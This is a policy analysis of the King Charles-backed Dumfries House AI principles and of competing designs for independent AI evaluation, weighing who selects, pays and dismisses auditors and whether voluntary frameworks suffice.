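Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) relays a Politico report that each principle comes with "practical implications". People should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. Children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation. Data centres built without involving local people, or in ways that damage the environment, may prove environmentally and politically unsustainable.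 ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the document also tells developers to address "potential existential risks".

The right of appeal is the easiest of these to check, because a patient or student can find out whether there is a human to appeal to. But a hospital or school would usually have to provide that person, and Ditchley's list of contributors includes no hospitals or schools. The AI companies in the talks were therefore partly agreeing to duties that other organisations would have to carry out.

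#### What the text disclaims

The principles are meant to supply values and limits against which people can judge their choices. The Ditchley Foundation says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" and that the principles cannot settle every philosophical question, such as what form AI will ultimately take. No body checks compliance, and there are no penalties. The King said the principles could never be the final word on such a fast-moving subject.

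He also called for "more rapid and practical implementation", without saying who should carry it out. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was up to engineers to turn the principles into responsible practice. He wanted them to be clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, to test and monitor systems as they change, and to be able to intervene when something goes wrong. Company safety frameworks already include some of these measures, so the principles would add most where a framework is missing or covers too little.

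#### What is known about the drafting

The talks were confidential. The King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but did not say what it was about or who gave way. LaCasse writes that Ditchley drafted the text, while Ditchley says only that the principles "evolved" through discussions it facilitated. Its announcement includes no earlier drafts, no rule for deciding what went in and no record of objections. The organisers at Asilomar were more open in 2017, when they published an account of their method.

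A reasonable argument for confidentiality is that an executive may admit a danger or accept a limit in private when doing so in public would upset investors. But a company can also use private talks to weaken a framework's wording without anyone outside finding out.

It is unclear whether the companies signed. The BBC called several of them signatories, according to LaCasse. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles*, a weaker source, relays a report that no company formally signed and that royal sources described the companies' involvement as "voluntary support". Ditchley's announcement lists contributors but no signatories. The companies named certainly took part, and OpenAI's George Osborne publicly welcomed the principles, but it may not be possible to hold the companies to anything beyond that.

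#### Prestige and mandate

None of the three grounds for authority fits this process very well. The participants had plenty of expertise, but the headings hardly draw on it, since it takes no specialist knowledge to say that AI should be safe and honest. They came from a fairly broad range of sectors, but only by invitation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham came to the reception at Buckingham Palace, but his government had not told Ditchley to write rules, and he is pursuing an international agreement on AI separately.

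The process did have prestige. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that coming to the palace carried a certain cachet, and that Britain had a voice partly because it was not competing with America and China for the lead in AI. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, said the gathering would have been impossible without the King. As ABC News points out, political power in Britain belongs to elected leaders, while the hereditary monarchy can only nudge policymakers and business leaders. Prestige helps a convenor attract participants, but it gives those participants no authority over anyone else.

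This is mostly harmless while the text is non-binding, but it would become a problem if a government or court began to treat the principles as the accepted standard of good practice. Something similar happened when SB 53 made the companies' voluntary frameworks a legal requirement.

### Which harms count

The Dumfries House Principles cover far more subjects than a typical company framework. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and METR and SecureBio built their methods around such dangers. A test of whether a model can help make a virus does not show whether hiring software rejects applicants unfairly.

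The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum. In its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Miranda Bogen and colleagues warn that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, miss the most consequential ways in which risks arise, or protect AI companies more than the public. Their example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in a hiring decision and gives employers considerable freedom to judge whether theirs do.

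One defence of the narrower frameworks is that catastrophes are irreversible. A worker who suffers discrimination can in principle go to court, and a city can amend a weak law after a few years, but lawsuits and amendments would do little to help after an engineered pandemic. Another defence is that discrimination, fraud and misuse of personal data were already illegal in many places before anyone wrote a safety framework, while no rules covered models that could help build weapons.

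In practice, broader coverage would also mean sending different evaluators to different companies. A developer can test a model's knowledge of virology in a laboratory before release, but whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on how the employer set it up, who applied, and what the manager did with the score. The developer of the underlying model may know none of this, so adding a paragraph on hiring to Anthropic's policy would achieve very little.

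These are good reasons for METR to specialise, but weaker reasons for a government to look no further than METR's specialism. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know why the software gave her a low score, and the company has the records, so a legal right is hard to use without some kind of assessment. Officials who hear that independent experts have examined a model may also assume that they looked at everything.

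A Tech Policy Press article makes a related criticism of testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates models. The center has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the article, its security tests may be rigorous, but they are not independent of industry influence. The article calls for a research capacity outside both the industry and the intelligence community that would cover the full range of public concerns, including data privacy and information integrity.

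A charity may study whatever its donors and staff consider important. This becomes a legitimacy problem when its choice of subject becomes the official definition of AI safety, because a few philanthropists have then in effect decided which harms deserve inspection. The breadth of the Dumfries House Principles only partly addresses this problem, since it is much easier to cover ten subjects when nobody has to measure any of them.

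### Who selects, who pays and who can dismiss

An evaluator that charges for its work has a reason to go easy on a developer that can choose not to rehire it. A simple calculation shows roughly how strong that reason can be.

Suppose a developer hires an auditor once a year for $1 million, with a 90% chance of rehiring the same auditor after a favourable report and a 50% chance after a critical one. An auditor that always writes favourable reports can expect nine more audits on average (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If it writes one critical report and only favourable ones afterwards, it can expect five (0.5 × (1 + 9)). The critical report therefore reduces its expected income by $4 million.

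#### A clearinghouse

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that the US government create a clearinghouse to accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. They point out that nobody relies on carmakers' own assessments of crash safety, and that drug companies can't certify their own drugs. Their scheme would go further than financial auditing, where an independent board oversees auditors but listed companies still choose and pay their own.

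Suppose the clearinghouse chose at random among ten auditors. A critical report would cost its author nothing as long as the developer stayed in the scheme, but joining is optional, so the developer could leave. If a critical report made it leave with the same probabilities as before, the scheme would still lose four audits, and each auditor's share of the loss would be 0.4 of an audit, or $400,000. Each auditor would have a tenth of its former incentive to go easy. The clearinghouse would lose $4 million in fees, so it would need protection from the same pressure. A compulsory fee would remove most of the problem, though it would be harder to get through Congress.

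Garcia and Singh also worry about political pressure. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced federal agencies' independence and expertise. These include *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter*, a dispute over the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission. This helps explain why they want private auditors to do the technical work. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and an administration that wanted lenient audits could pressure the people who accredit and assign the auditors.

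The scheme could also lose expertise. An auditor who has spent months inside a company knows where to look, and random assignment wastes some of that knowledge. Few groups can properly test a model's knowledge of virology, so the clearinghouse would often have only two or three auditors to choose from, or would have to wait for one to become free.

#### Commercial assurance and licensed verifiers

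A simpler option is to let developers buy assurance from commercial firms that an accreditation body has judged competent. Firms could grow quickly to meet demand, and companies already know how to buy such services. One advocate who argued for this in Fortune sells AI assurance and would gain if more companies had to buy it. Accreditation shows that a firm can do the work, but it doesn't change the arithmetic in the example above, because the developer still decides whether to renew the contract.

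Fathom, an American non-profit, wants governments to license private verifiers, usually called independent verification organisations. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a limit on a certain kind of risk, and the verifiers would work out how to test for them. A developer that passed would get some legal protection if someone later sued it. Of the private schemes, this one has the clearest mandate, because public officials decide what the verifiers are for. But if a developer can choose any licensed verifier and get the same protection, it has an incentive to pick the most lenient, so competition among verifiers could weaken the tests. The regulator would have to withdraw licences from lax verifiers, and would need enough expertise of its own to recognise them.

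The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* would keep testing with non-profits, funded jointly by companies, governments and donors so that no auditor depended on a single funder. The auditor would run each test with the company's preferred software and again with a standard set-up, and publish both results when the model was released. But the company would choose which tests to request, and might submit the model only a week before release, well short of the EU code's 20 business days.

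#### Europe and Britain

The EU code of practice normally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their most advanced models. There are exceptions if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is understandable in such a small field, but a company that offers unattractive terms may well find nobody. The developer also chooses the evaluator. Under the AI Act, however, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which gives a public authority the final say over who evaluates it.

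In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the British government plans a professional code of ethics, an agreed set of skills and eventually certification for individual practitioners. It puts this ahead of accrediting firms because the technical standards for judging them are still immature. That order is sensible, but the work will take years, and in the meantime developers can still choose and dismiss their evaluators.

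| Scheme | Who selects | Who pays | Who accredits | Who can dismiss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through a fee | The clearinghouse, under government oversight | Presumably the clearinghouse | Delay and political pressure |
| Commercial assurance | The developer | The developer | An accreditation body | The developer | Lenient auditors win contracts |
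| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | The government | The developer can switch; the government can revoke a licence | Verifiers compete to be lenient |
| Non-profits with mixed funding | The developer | Companies, governments and donors | Nobody | The developer, by not returning | Short tests that the company requests |
| EU code | The developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | Not fixed for tests before release | Nobody, though evaluators must be qualified | Whoever appointed the evaluator | Too few evaluators to enforce the rule |
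| UK roadmap | The customer | The customer | Eventually a professional body | The customer | Slow, and no early change to who chooses |

The clearinghouse does most to protect evaluators from the companies they examine, and design choices such as a compulsory fee and fixed terms for its directors can reduce its main risks. But it would mainly address independence. An auditor who is accredited, randomly assigned and paid from a common pool still needs to know how much risk is too much. No American law gives AI auditors a limit like the one nuclear regulators set on core damage, so the auditor would have to use the developer's threshold or invent one. Fathom's scheme comes closer to filling this gap, provided the government sets the limit and doesn't leave it to the verifiers.

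### The case for staying voluntary

Some people would rather keep the state out of setting AI safety rules. A company can rewrite its framework in weeks when a new danger appears, whereas California took two legislative sessions to pass a fairly mild law. The people who understand the models best mostly work for developers or small private institutes, and would have to teach a regulator before it could supervise them.

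The Cato Institute's criticism of the White House framework adds an argument for voluntary frameworks. Anyone can read Anthropic's safety policy and compare it with the previous version, but nobody outside the process could see the government's criteria. If official control is secret, the public may learn more from a voluntary document. This is a strong argument against secrecy but a weaker one against law, because the EU code and SB 53 are both public.

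Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind valued the Dumfries House initiative on voluntary principles for a different reason, that it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about human values and how countries work together, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Thesis9 suggests a more practical benefit, that campaigners and journalists can quote the principles when a company acts against them. For example, if a company welcomed the principles and later sold a product designed to manipulate children, critics could quote its statement welcoming them.

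The main reply is that a company can withdraw its goodwill whenever it likes. In 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, set out principles that included promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. In February 2025 Google removed those promises, as Fortune (2025) reported, a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that didn't mention the promises. Critics quoted the old text, but Google did not have to restore it or explain why it was removed.

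Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as if they alone decide what happens. He pointed to recent cyberattacks and to warnings that AI could undermine the encryption that protects data online. He also complained that governments had been courting AI companies with incentives while the companies warned that their products were dangerous.

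Google didn't need anyone else's agreement to drop its pledge. A later legislature could also weaken or repeal SB 53, but its members would have to vote in public, and voters could remove them for it.

Burnham wants countries to agree on binding "guardrails" for AI while Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and he has said that waiting until then would be too slow.
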